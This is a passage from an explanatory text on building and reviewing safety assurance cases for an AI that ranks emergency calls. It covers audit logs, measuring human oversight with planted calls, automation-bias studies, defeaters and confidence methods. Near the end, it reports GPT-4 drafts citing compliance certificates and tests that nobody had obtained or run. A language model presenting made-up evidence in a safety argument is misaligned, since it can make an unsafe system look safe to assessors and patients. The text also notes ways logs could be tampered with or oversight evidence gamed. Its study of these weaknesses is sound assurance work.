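Someone who controls the whole file could change the time and recalculate every later code. Someone could also delete the last hundred entries, and the shorter chain would still pass. SuperLocalMemory records the chain's length and latest code in a separate file to detect such deletions, but that file is on the same computer, so an intruder could alter both files. In *Mandato*, an outside service timestamps a code for each batch of entries. More simply, the emergency service could send the latest code to its assessor every hour.

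A hash chain shows that a log entry has not changed since the system wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the system logged every event. For example, a dispatcher may click on a call and look away, and the intact log will still record that the dispatcher opened it.

Privacy law discourages long retention because emergency calls contain some of the most sensitive information people disclose. If the service deletes its logs after the six-month minimum, it will have only about 24 misranked critical calls to study at any time. If dispatchers caught 6 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share they catch would run from about 12% to 45%, which is too wide to be much use.

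One solution is to keep the recordings outside the chain and put only their hashes in it. The service can then delete a recording without breaking the chain, and anyone can check a copy produced in court against the hash. But clinicians can't reconsider whether a call was critical once its recording is gone, so they should label the call before the service deletes the recording. The service can then keep a reduced entry for several years, with the ranks, times, label and outcome but no name, address or transcript. The service would still need legal advice, because a rare illness and an exact time may be enough to identify a patient.

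### Three claims about intervention

People who say that an AI has "human oversight" may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different records.

| Claim | Records that support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A dispatcher could intervene. | Screen design, access rights, staffing rota, training results, timed drills | Dispatchers may never use the button. |
| A dispatcher did intervene. | Override records, with what the dispatcher saw and did | The change may have been useless or harmful. |
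| Intervention reduced harm. | Patients' outcomes, compared with what would have happened otherwise | The comparison may be unfair. |

Showing even that somebody could intervene requires more than an override button. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports an argument that an overseer is effective only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An ambulance dispatcher has causal power if the button works and the ambulance follows the new ranking, and epistemic access if the screen gives enough information to recognise a mistake. Fatigue at four in the morning weakens self-control. Intentions are at risk if managers count calls handled per hour, because every check lowers the dispatcher's count. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm a person's career.

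The law mostly concerns the first claim, override statistics concern the second, and G6 requires the third. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that reduces the frequency and severity of harm. It also takes into account the risks that human intervention introduces.

### 24,000 overrides and 12 catches

Suppose a year's log shows that dispatchers overrode 24,000 of the AI's rankings (6%), or about 66 a day. In a report to the regulator, this would look like active oversight. In the same year, the AI ranked 48 critical calls as non-urgent, and dispatchers raised the priority of 12 of them (25%).

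If dispatchers had overridden 6% of calls at random, they would have raised about three of the 48 misranked critical calls, so they did better than chance. But 36 critically ill patients still waited among the non-urgent calls, and only one override in 2,000 raised a misranked critical call.

The other 23,988 overrides need examining too. Many may have sensibly reordered less serious calls, but suppose 20 of them moved a critical call down to non-urgent. The override rate would still be 6%, and the number of critical patients ranked low after the dispatchers' review would be 48 − 12 + 20 = 56, compared with 48 if the dispatchers had accepted every AI ranking.

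A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. Two control rooms could both override 0.5% of rankings, one because dispatchers read every low-ranked call and usually agree with a good AI, and the other because they have stopped reading those calls. Opening times in the log would reveal dispatchers who never open the calls, but not those who open them without paying attention.

### Planted calls

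The service could tell the two rooms apart by planting test cases. A supervisor adds a simulated critical call to the list with a deliberately low rank, then records whether a dispatcher raises the rank. As soon as someone does, or after three minutes, the screen reveals the test so that nobody sends an ambulance.

Twenty planted calls are enough to distinguish a dispatch room that catches 75% of errors from one that catches 25%. The first would raise fewer than ten of the 20 calls only about 0.4% of the time, and the second would raise ten or more about 1.4% of the time. A more precise claim requires more calls. For example, to show at 95% confidence that dispatchers catch more than 75% of such errors, the service would need them to raise at least 83 of 100 planted calls.

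The planted calls have to be as hard to spot as the AI's real mistakes. If the supervisor plants callers who scream that someone has stopped breathing, the test will overstate how well dispatchers catch errors, because the AI rarely misranks those calls. Real misranked calls from earlier years, re-recorded by actors, would be better. Dispatchers are probably least attentive in the busiest hours, when a fake call might also delay help for a real patient. The service could add staff to prevent delays, but that would make the test easier.

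Rarity itself makes errors easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Among 300,000 low-ranked calls a year, 48 errors amount to one in 6,250. Someone who spent a minute on each call would listen for about 104 hours between errors. Reviewing every low-ranked call this way would take 5,000 hours a year, or roughly three full-time staff. The service might well be able to afford them, but keeping them alert would be harder. Planting 100 calls a year would help only slightly, because reviewers would still hear only about one error in 2,000 low-ranked calls.

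### Do experts notice when the AI is wrong?

The 25% catch rate is invented, but experiments suggest it is not unrealistically low. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

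Explanations of the AI's output may not help overseers much. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) randomised 457 American clinicians, who diagnosed written cases with 73% accuracy without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model, the drop was still 9.1 points, though the images should have made the bias visible. This is discouraging for Article 14, which depends on overseers interpreting the output correctly.

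Training does not fully prevent over-reliance on AI either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 14 points lower than those whose advice was sound.

All three studies used test cases in which no patient was at risk. Doctors might take more care with real patients, or less if many others are waiting.

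The results for public decisions are more mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, including 1,345 civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This is somewhat reassuring about algorithms in particular, but bad advice from an expert also misleads people. A 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination.

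Supervisors' confidence is a poor guide to whether their oversight works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a controlled study of 36 people who supervised an AI that wrote software. They felt confident, but they missed defects that produced no visible error because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular fault. A survey in which dispatchers say they would notice a misranked call is therefore weak support for G10, the claim that they recognise such calls.

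Studies of clinical software have examined the opposite habit, overriding too often. Hospital prescribing systems warn doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. In a study of American inpatients, Nanji and colleagues (2018) found that staff overrode 73% of such alerts and that 60% of the overrides were appropriate. Wong and colleagues (2018) examined 2,448 overridden alerts in intensive care and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from drugs followed inappropriate overrides about six times as often as appropriate ones.

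A hospital with a very high override rate may have alert software that raises too many false alarms, doctors who have stopped reading the alerts, or both. Reviewers had to read individual cases to find out which. For the call ranker, clinicians could likewise review a random 500 of the 24,000 overrides, without knowing which rank came from the AI and which from the dispatcher.

### An override changes the outcome

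Judging the AI by patient outcomes can be misleading because an override can change the outcome. Suppose the AI ranks a man with chest pain as non-urgent, a dispatcher raises the call's priority, and the crew treats him in time. He goes home the next day. If the service defines critical patients as those who die or need intensive care, the AI's low ranking will look correct and the override needless. The AI will therefore appear more accurate when dispatchers are better at catching its errors. A delay can also turn a mild case into a critical one, and the AI will then appear to have misjudged a call that it ranked reasonably.

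Statisticians describe the difficulty with two potential outcomes for each patient. Let Yᵢ(raised) be 1 if patient i would die after the dispatcher raised the call and 0 otherwise, and let Yᵢ(low) be the same for a call left where it was. The number of deaths that the 12 overrides prevented is:

Σ [Yᵢ(low) − Yᵢ(raised)]

The service observes only the second term for these 12 patients and only the first term for the 36 whose priority nobody raised. Comparing the groups can be badly misleading because dispatchers probably raised the priority of the callers who sounded worst. If 4 of the 12 die (33%) and 6 of the 36 die (17%), overriding seems to double the risk of death, even though the 12 might have died even more often if they had waited.

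Part of the problem is straightforward to fix by having clinicians listen to the recording, without knowing the rank or the outcome, and judge how urgent the call was at the time. Their labels show whether the AI was wrong, regardless of what the dispatcher did next, but not whether raising the call's rank helped.

For that, the service needs a fair comparison, such as putting a second dispatcher on low-ranked calls during randomly chosen shifts. Over a year, each group of shifts would contain about 24 misranked critical calls. If dispatchers caught 6 in the ordinary shifts and 18 in the others, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. The same comparison would not reveal an effect on deaths. If earlier help saves one in five of these patients, 12 extra catches would prevent two or three deaths among some 4,000 critical patients in each group, too few to distinguish from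 ordinary variation. To judge the effect on deaths, the service would have to rely on shorter waiting times and on medical research about how much delay matters.

With this evidence, the author can fill in the branch under G6:

- G6 (goal): Dispatcher review reduces the risk from misranked critical calls to a tolerable level.
  - G9 (goal): Dispatchers look at low-ranked calls while there is still time to help the patient.
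    - Sn11 (solution): Audit log, opening times of low-ranked calls
  - G10 (goal): Dispatchers raise at least 75% of the critical calls that the AI misranks.
    - Sn12 (solution): Results for planted calls
    - Sn13 (solution): Override records matched with clinicians' labels
  - G11 (goal): The screen lets a dispatcher change any ranking.
    - Sn2 (solution): Screen design document, section on changing a ranking
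  - G29 (goal, undeveloped): Dispatchers move very few critical calls down by mistake.
  - G30 (goal, undeveloped): Patients whose calls dispatchers raise get help early enough to benefit.

Dispatchers caught 12 of the AI's 48 errors, which refutes the numerical claim now in G10. Even allowing for chance, the true catch rate is unlikely to be above 39%. The service could improve the review or stop relying on it. The AI still makes fewer of these errors than unaided dispatchers, so the author might argue that the ranker is safe enough without any credit for review. It would be more honest to argue this than to keep the present G6, but if the AI's error rate doubled to 96 a year, dispatchers catching 25% would leave 72 patients waiting.

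### Do oversight duties only shift the blame?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks laws like Article 14 can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a human has the final say, and the vendor and the agency can blame that human when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

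The call ranker's log could make this worse. If a patient dies, the log will identify the dispatcher and record when she opened the call and that she left it at the bottom of the ranking, but it will contain nothing about the manager who cut the night shift or the engineer who chose the training data.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it places duties on organisations. The provider must design for oversight, and the emergency service must supply competent people with enough support, so if a dispatcher had 34 calls on her screen and no help, that is evidence against her employer. This is a fair reading of Article 26, though it may not stop a newspaper or a disciplinary panel from blaming the dispatcher first.

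Another reply is that poor oversight may still be better than none. Twelve patients a year got help sooner, and if the AI suddenly began ranking every call as non-urgent, dispatchers would surely notice before the change appeared in any quarterly statistic. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, objects to treating oversight as a "panacea", but oversight can be useful without being one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluators measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental workload and recovery, rather than check that an approval button exists.

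Green would not abolish human involvement either. Under his proposal, an agency must first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. An assurance case with a measured catch rate under G6 would meet much of the demand for evidence, but it would not give the public the power to reject the plan.

His criticism seems right about any case that cites the override button, or the 24,000 overrides, as proof of safety. The service can also address the blame by agreeing with the dispatchers' union, before the ranker goes live, that managers will use planted calls and opening times to judge staffing and screen design, not to discipline individuals. Without such an agreement, dispatchers have a good reason to protect themselves by opening every call for a second and overriding a few at random, which would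 make the log unreliable as evidence of oversight.

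## Doubts, counter-arguments and the measurement of confidence

If dispatchers open every call for a second to protect themselves, the opening times in the audit log no longer show that they look at low-ranked calls. Engineers call a stated reason for doubt like this a defeater. It can threaten a claim that otherwise looks well supported, so an author who finds one should record it in the case, along with how it was handled.

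### Three kinds of defeater

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) sort defeaters by what they attack, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater, such as "Tweety is a penguin", attacks the claim. An undermining defeater, such as "Tweety is a bat", attacks the evidence. An undercutting defeater, such as "Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still too young", attacks the inference, so the premise is true but the conclusion is doubtful.

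In the call ranker's case, goal G5 claims that the recorded calls represent the calls that the service will receive. The evidence is a comparison of the test calls with a full year of calls (Sn9). All three kinds of defeater could apply:

| Kind | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Next month the service takes over a district where many callers speak another language. |
| Undermining | The evidence | The analyst compared the wrong file of test calls. |
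| Undercutting | The inference | The comparison covered symptoms and times of day, but not where the callers were. |

The author would have to narrow the claim in the first example, redo the comparison in the second and extend it in the third.

People use these terms inconsistently. The GSN standard from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group first uses "undercutting" for facts that challenge an inference. For example, the fact that a road is private undercuts the inference that a driver doing 80 mph on it is breaking the speed limit. A later chapter uses the word for any challenge made directly with evidence, and a footnote says the next version will resolve the difference. A reviewer should therefore name the target of a challenge as well as its type.

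### Recording doubt in GSN

One of GSN's two ways to record doubt is the assurance claim point, the small black square that AMLAS uses to attach arguments about data and training. A square on an arrow leads to a separate argument that the connection is appropriate, and a square on a solution or context leads to an argument that the document it refers to is trustworthy.

These separate arguments deal with "assurance deficits", which are gaps in knowledge that limit confidence. In the working group's example, the safety case for an insulin pump refers to the pump's design document, but a patient might have altered the pump since the engineers wrote that document. The confidence argument is that nobody has reported such tampering and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it. Keeping this discussion separate keeps the main diagram readable, but a hurried assessor may never follow the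 square to the confidence argument.

The other way is the dialectic extension, which the working group added in 2021. A goal or solution can challenge any element or arrow through a dashed line with an open arrowhead, and a cross marks whatever the challenge defeats. Someone can then challenge the challenge. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) illustrates this with a claim that a team has identified all threats to a system. A critic names a threat missing from the register, and the team answers that the threat is unrealistic where the system operates. That answer may be right, but it is also an easy way to dismiss an awkward threat, so the team has to cite a description of the operating environment.

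The author also has to decide how much of the argument a defeat affects. If a challenge defeats one of three goals that support a broader goal, the standard lets the author judge that the other two are still enough to support it. It suggests recording the reasons alongside the diagram.

### When the test calls came from one region

Suppose the emergency service covers a city, with 6,000 critical calls a year, and the countryside around it, with 2,000. All 3,000 critical calls in the acceptance test came from the city. An assessor notices this and adds a challenge:

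- G5 (goal): The recorded calls represent the calls that the service will receive.
  - Sn9 (solution): Comparison of the test calls with a full year of calls
  - CG1 (goal, challenges the arrow from G5 to Sn9): The comparison ignored region, and every test call came from the city.
    - CSn1 (solution): Locations of the test calls

The challenge points at the arrow linking the evidence to the claim because the comparison is accurate within its limits. The standard warns that people can easily challenge sound evidence when they should challenge how it is used.

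The service can first work out how much the doubt matters. If the AI misranks 0.6% of the city's critical calls, as it did in the test, it will misrank 36 a year. The 1% limit allows 80 in total, which leaves 44 for the countryside, or 2.2% of the critical calls there. The AI would therefore have to misrank critical calls there at nearly four times the city rate to exceed the limit. Rural callers may have worse phone lines and different accidents, so nobody can rule this out from the city's results.

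A comparison of the two populations' ages and illnesses would be weak evidence because, unlike a test, it would not show how the AI ranks rural calls. Suppose the provider tests the AI on 1,000 critical rural calls and it misranks seven. The enlarged test now has 4,000 calls, 25 of them misranked, with city and rural calls in the same proportion as in real life. The upper 95% bound on the misranking rate is about 0.87%, so the result still supports the 1% claim.

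For rural calls alone, the upper bound is about 1.3%, so the test does not show that the AI meets the 1% limit for rural callers. Suppose also that all the rural calls in the test came from the summer half of the year. The test would then not cover the roughly 1,000 critical calls a year that come from the countryside in winter. At the rates in the tests, the AI would misrank about 43 of the other 7,000 critical calls, so it would have to misrank more than 37 of the winter calls to exceed the limit of 80. That is about five times its summer rate, which seems unlikely, but nobody has measured the winter rate.

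Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe what can happen to a defeater. If investigation confirms it, the author must change the case and perhaps the system. If investigation refutes it, the original argument stands. The developers may also accept a confirmed defeater as a residual risk if it is small enough. CG1 was true, so the author could not refute it and had to extend the test. The author can keep it in the diagram, marked as resolved, so that the next assessor does not have to raise it again. The doubt about winter calls is a candidate for acceptance:

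- CG2 (goal, challenges the arrow from G5 to Sn9): No test call came from the countryside in winter.

### Arguing by removing doubts

Goodenough and colleagues would build the whole case by eliminative argumentation, in which a claim is justified only to the extent that someone has removed the reasons for doubting it. A successful test supports a claim only by eliminating a particular doubt.

Goodenough and colleagues use the example of a medical device's keypad. The claim is that its markings are unambiguous, and the evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. They list six doubts about this evidence. For instance, the reviewers may have looked at an old design, or the people in the trial may have been unlike the real users. Four of the six have been dealt with, so confidence is "4 out of 6". They call this count a "Baconian probability", after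 the philosopher Francis Bacon, but it is not a fraction and has little or nothing to do with the chance that the claim is true. The two remaining doubts, about unusual users and unusual conditions of use, closely resemble the doubt about one region.

The count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one, so an author could turn 4 out of 6 into 14 out of 16 by inventing ten trivial doubts and removing them. Goodenough and colleagues say that the second number is "not so interesting" and that the remaining doubts matter most. If so, the list of remaining doubts is the useful product, and the score could be dropped without much loss.

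In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the software vendor BlackBerry QNX describes how it combines the method with GSN. It asks its engineers to argue that the system is unsafe, hoping to make good use of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who call their approach Assurance 2.0, prefer to keep a positive argument and attack it with defeaters. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), describes assurance cases "floundering" when faced with new challenges such as autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

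The standard they set is high. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, the justification for using a system should be "indefeasible": its developers must have dealt with objections so thoroughly that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Authors may use only five kinds of argument step:

- Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one.
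- Substitution carries a claim from one property or description of the system to another.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts.
- Calculation derives a number from other numbers.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to an observation.

The first four should be deductive, as Rushby proposed in 2015. Assurance 2.0 permits an inductive step in exceptional cases, but Bloomfield and Rushby would rather the author mark the missing premise with an unsupported claim such as "something missing here". This shows readers where the doubt lies, which a general label of "inductive" does not.

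Bloomfield and colleagues give an open defeater stronger effects than GSN does. They treat the part of the argument it points to as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that part, up to the top claim. The case stays open until somebody resolves the doubt or formally accepts it. Under this rule, CG1 alone would have kept the call ranker's case incomplete.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that developers who build a machine-learning system before writing its assurance case may find no reasons to put in the case, because the system lacks the design structure that could supply them. The call ranker's provider has this problem, since it can give statistical reasons for believing G3 but cannot explain why the AI ranks a particular call correctly. Recent work such as *Defeater Cards* (2026) also aims to manage doubts better, but that will not supply the missing explanation.

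### Can anyone calculate confidence?

Suppose a claim needs five sub-claims, all of which must be true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If they are independent, confidence in the claim is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If they are not independent, it could be lower. The chance that at least one sub-claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the five doubts, so confidence is at least:

1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75

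Confidence falls to 75% only if no two sub-claims are ever false together. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies both methods to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It states that both assume independence, but Bloomfield and Rushby's derivation shows that the second method does not require independence.

They expect a good estimate to lie between the two figures. That range is too narrow when the sub-claims could be false for the same reason. If all five would be false only because the same person mislabelled the test calls, they are either all true or all false, and confidence in the claim is 95%.

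Both methods also lower the confidence figure as a case grows. With every item of evidence at 99%, the first method gives 53% for a case with 64 items and 8% for one with 256. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an extra step can improve an argument while lowering the calculated figure. The aviation standard DO-178C requires more intermediate steps for its most critical software, because several small, well-checked steps are more convincing than one large step.

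Bayesian networks can represent shared causes. An engineer draws the uncertain statements, connects those that influence each other and gives each a table of probabilities. For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that the test calls represent real use. She is 95% confident in the 1% claim if they do and 50% confident if they don't:

(0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.91

If she learns that all the calls came from the city and cuts the 90% to 40%, the result falls to 68%. The numbers are hard to find. A statement with five true-or-false influences needs a table of 32 probabilities, and there is rarely any data for any of them.

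Dempster-Shafer theory lets an expert leave some belief uncommitted. One expert might assign 0.7 to "the test calls are representative" and 0.1 to "they are not", and leave 0.2 uncommitted. A second might assign 0.6 to the first statement and leave 0.4 uncommitted. The theory's rule multiplies the experts' figures, discards the 0.06 where they contradict each other and rescales the rest. The combined belief that the calls are representative is about 0.87. Combining the figures this way makes sense only if the experts' evidence is independent. If both listened to the same 50 recordings, the rule counts those recordings twice.

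The rule can also give badly wrong results when experts disagree. In an example by the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each assigns the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Combining their opinions with the rule gives 100% confidence in a tumour, which both doctors had thought very unlikely.

In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposals, five based on Bayesian networks, five on Dempster-Shafer theory or similar methods and two on other ideas. They altered the proposers' published examples and showed that the techniques could produce implausible results. They also found that proposers usually supported their techniques with an example that gave a plausible answer, although a controlled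 experiment or a study of past systems would have been better evidence. They concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

Averaging confidence across hazards can give an implausible result. Suppose there are ten hazards, and the service is 99% confident that it controls each of nine but knows that it does not control the tenth. The average is 89%, although the system is plainly unsafe.

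Bloomfield and Rushby respond by restricting how the numbers are used. Reviewers first judge whether the argument is sound, and calculate probabilities only if it is. The case with the tenth hazard would fail at the first step. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little importance to the final figure and use the calculation to find weak branches or compare two versions of an argument. This avoids the worst results, but it also gives up the original hope that regulators could use a number to judge whether a case is good enough. In 2015, Rushby had described himself as more optimistic about probabilistic methods than the NASA report on which he based his own, but even then he conceded that there was no generally agreed way to assess inductive arguments.

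An expert's unaided judgement has not been validated either, but that does not make the calculated numbers any better. For the call ranker, the upper bound of 0.87% deserves more trust than any overall confidence score, because it comes from counted errors. The assessor can discuss the remaining doubts in words. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* similarly expects that engineers will often deal with defeaters until none seems significant and then call their confidence "adequate".

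### What an independent reviewer checks

The GSN standard sets out a staged review based on a method by Tim Kelly. It lists four steps and then describes a fifth, auditing the evidence.

| Step | What the reviewer checks | A fault in the call ranker's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Comprehension | What the claims, evidence and assumptions are | A strategy contains a claim that nobody has supported. |
| 2. Form | Whether the argument is connected and free of loops | The labels and the AI's rankings each serve as evidence for the other. |
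| 3. Expression | Whether the author has explained enough to judge the argument | Nobody has defined "critical". |
| 4. Criticism | Whether the premises are enough for the conclusion | The test covers one region. |
| 5. Evidence | Whether the documents exist, support the claims and deserve trust | The test report concerns an older version of the AI. |

The order saves work. If the reviewer cannot follow an argument at step 3, it may seem weak at step 4 only because the author explained it badly. Software can do some of the checks at step 2, but step 4 takes knowledge of the field. The standard suggests six things to ask about there:

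- **Coverage:** does the evidence deal with the whole claim?
- **Dependency:** do two apparently separate lines of evidence share a flaw?
- **Definition:** are the conditions too narrow, as in "the system is safe on Tuesdays"?
- **Directness:** does the evidence concern the product, or only the process that made it?
- **Relevance:** does it concern this version of the system?
- **Robustness:** would a small change in the evidence overturn the conclusion?

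The acceptance test would have done poorly on the last question, since three more misses would have reversed the result.

Reviewers must also look for facts that the author left out, which is one of the hardest parts of the job according to the standard. The city's ambulance crews have been complaining about the AI for months, but the diagram doesn't show this, so reviewers have to know whom to ask.

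The depth of a safety case assessment depends on the risk. Under the ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), independent safety assessors first understand the system and its importance for safety, then decide how rigorous the assessment should be. They assess the argument, the evidence and the developer's judgement that the risk is acceptable. Their report must also give evidence and arguments for their own conclusions.

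### Do reviewers find the faults?

Few experiments have planted faults in an assurance argument and counted how many of them reviewers find. Peer review at medical journals offers a rough comparison. Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers papers containing nine major planted errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine in the first paper. Training had only a small effect on how many errors they detected.

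Safety assessors may find more faults than the journal reviewers did, since they have more time and can question the author. But an assurance case is longer than a medical paper, and its evidence is spread over many documents. Two assessors who each found 29% of the faults, as the reviewers did, would together find about half if their findings were statistically independent. They would probably find fewer, because the same faults tend to be easy for everyone to find.

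The emergency service could measure how well the assessor finds faults, much as it measures its dispatchers' performance. It could plant ten faults in a copy of the diagram, such as a missing region or an outdated test report, and count how many the assessor reports. The same test would work for language models, which researchers are also trying as reviewers.

### When may a doubt be accepted, and by whom?

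Reviewers can always think of more doubts, so a review needs a stopping rule. Goodenough and colleagues stop when a claim is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group describes a more mechanical rule, in which reviewers apply a fixed list of guidewords to every part of the argument and stop when they have finished. This rule depends on the list being complete, which is as hard to show as the completeness of a hazard log.

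Bloomfield and Rushby propose sorting the remaining doubts into three levels by risk, meaning how likely the doubt is to cause a failure and how bad that failure would be. A significant doubt exceeds the acceptable threshold on its own, and the developers must remove or reduce it. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many of them could exceed it together, so someone has to count them. Ten might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even when added up. The finished case may contain only negligible doubts and minor ones whose total is under control.

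The doubt about winter calls from the countryside looks minor, because the AI would have to do five times worse than in summer to break the limit, and the service can check for that during the first winter. This doubt would be harder to accept if the case also contained unresolved doubts about labels and duplicate incidents, because the margin of 0.13 percentage points would have to cover them all.

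Whoever writes the case should not decide whether to accept a doubt, because they want the case finished. The assessor should judge whether the reasons for accepting it are good, but should not make the decision either, because the assessor does not run the control room and will not answer for a patient who dies. For the call ranker, the decision belongs mainly to the emergency service, which also sets the error limit. The provider must also agree, because Article 9 of the AI Act requires it to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A regulator can overrule both the service and the provider.

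Bloomfield and Rushby want the assessor to finish with a signed "sentencing statement" that gives a verdict on the system, the reasons for it, and the evidence that could prove it wrong. For the winter calls, the assessor could write that more than 37 misranked critical rural calls between October and March would prove the verdict wrong. The service could accept the doubt only until the end of that March.

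## Language models that write and check assurance cases

The doubt about winter calls is accepted only until the end of March. Somebody then has to reopen the assurance case, add the winter's results and rewrite any claims that no longer hold. The call ranker's diagram has about 30 goals, so an engineer could do this in a day or two. Real cases can be far larger. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Writing or revising a case for a complex system can take months, by which time the system may have changed again.

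Language models write quickly and cheaply, so researchers have tried them on four tasks: drafting a whole case, filling in an argument pattern, finding defeaters (reasons for doubt) and judging a finished case. Mistakes are more serious in some of these tasks than in others, because invented evidence can make an unsafe system look safe, while an invented objection wastes an engineer's time.

### Drafting a whole case

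*GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4 to write cases for two systems that already had published cases written by people. One system was an X-ray scanner, and the other was a learned component that recognises road conditions from tyre noise. The prompts included background on the system, the rules of GSN, both or neither. Four runs for each combination of system and prompt type produced 32 cases.

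Three raters compared these with the originals and scored them from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average score was 3.0 for the tyre-noise component and 3.4 for the scanner. Background and GSN rules together improved the tyre-noise average from 3.5 to 2.5, but the scanner's stayed at 3.5.

The raters were more generous when they judged whether elements were reasonable, even if the original did not contain them. One draft for the scanner added a goal about compliance with all relevant standards and cited "Compliance certification documents" and training records as evidence. Sivakumar and colleagues count these as valid elements, and they are valid in form, but GPT-4 had no information about whether the manufacturer held any such certificates. An engineer could use the draft as a list of documents to obtain, but one in a hurry might leave it unchanged. A draft for the call ranker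 could similarly cite a test on rural winter calls that nobody has run.

### Filling in a pattern

A pattern leaves the model less to make up, because people have already designed the argument. *SmartGSN* (Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues, 2024) describes an online tool that takes a pattern and information about the system from the user, has GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo fill in the placeholders, and turns the text into a GSN diagram for the user to correct.

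SmartGSN can also look for a known pattern in an existing case by measuring how similar their wording is. Odu and colleagues tested this feature on five cases that people had built from patterns, and the results depended heavily on the similarity threshold, which the user chooses. At a threshold of 0.2 out of 1, both models found a pattern in every case, but they found only one of the two used in the case for an underwater robot. At 0.4 they missed the pattern in a case for messaging software, and at 0.8 they found none.

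*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* compares human-written cases with 185 filled-in patterns and with the 32 drafts from the GPT-4 experiment, scoring how well the links between elements match, where 1 is a perfect match. The filled-in patterns scored 0.50 and the free drafts 0.18, as expected, since a pattern supplies the structure. But the machine-written cases came without links, and the researchers had GPT-4o add them afterwards, so some of the wrong links may be GPT-4o's mistakes rather than faults in the original drafts.

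The study also concludes that the models captured content more reliably than structure, because the filled-in patterns recovered 75% of the human elements and the free drafts 99%. This is weak evidence because the formula sets no minimum similarity. It pairs human and machine elements to maximize their total similarity, and a pair counts even if the two elements have nothing in common, so any case with enough elements would score 100%. The filled-in patterns had 17 elements on average and the human originals 24, a ratio of 71%, which is close enough to the reported 75% that the score may mostly reflect the number of elements. Automatic measures of wording are no more dependable. Sivakumar and colleagues calculated a text similarity of about 0.88 for their 32 drafts, while the graph study got 0.04 using a different calculation.

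In another part of the study, a program learned to distinguish human-written from machine-written cases. The best versions classified about 97% of the 72 test cases correctly, but 61 of those cases were machine-written, so a program that labelled every case machine-written would have scored 85%. Of the 46 human-written cases in the whole collection, 39 came from a single drone dataset, which used a different format and had no machine-written counterparts. The program may have learned to recognise that dataset, so an assessor should not rely on it to determine who wrote an argument.

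### A trial with a company's own documents

A model that can search a company's files can draw on existing evidence instead of inventing it. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on a product that detects wildfires with sensors and a camera. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital components, allows the small company that makes the detector to assess its own compliance.

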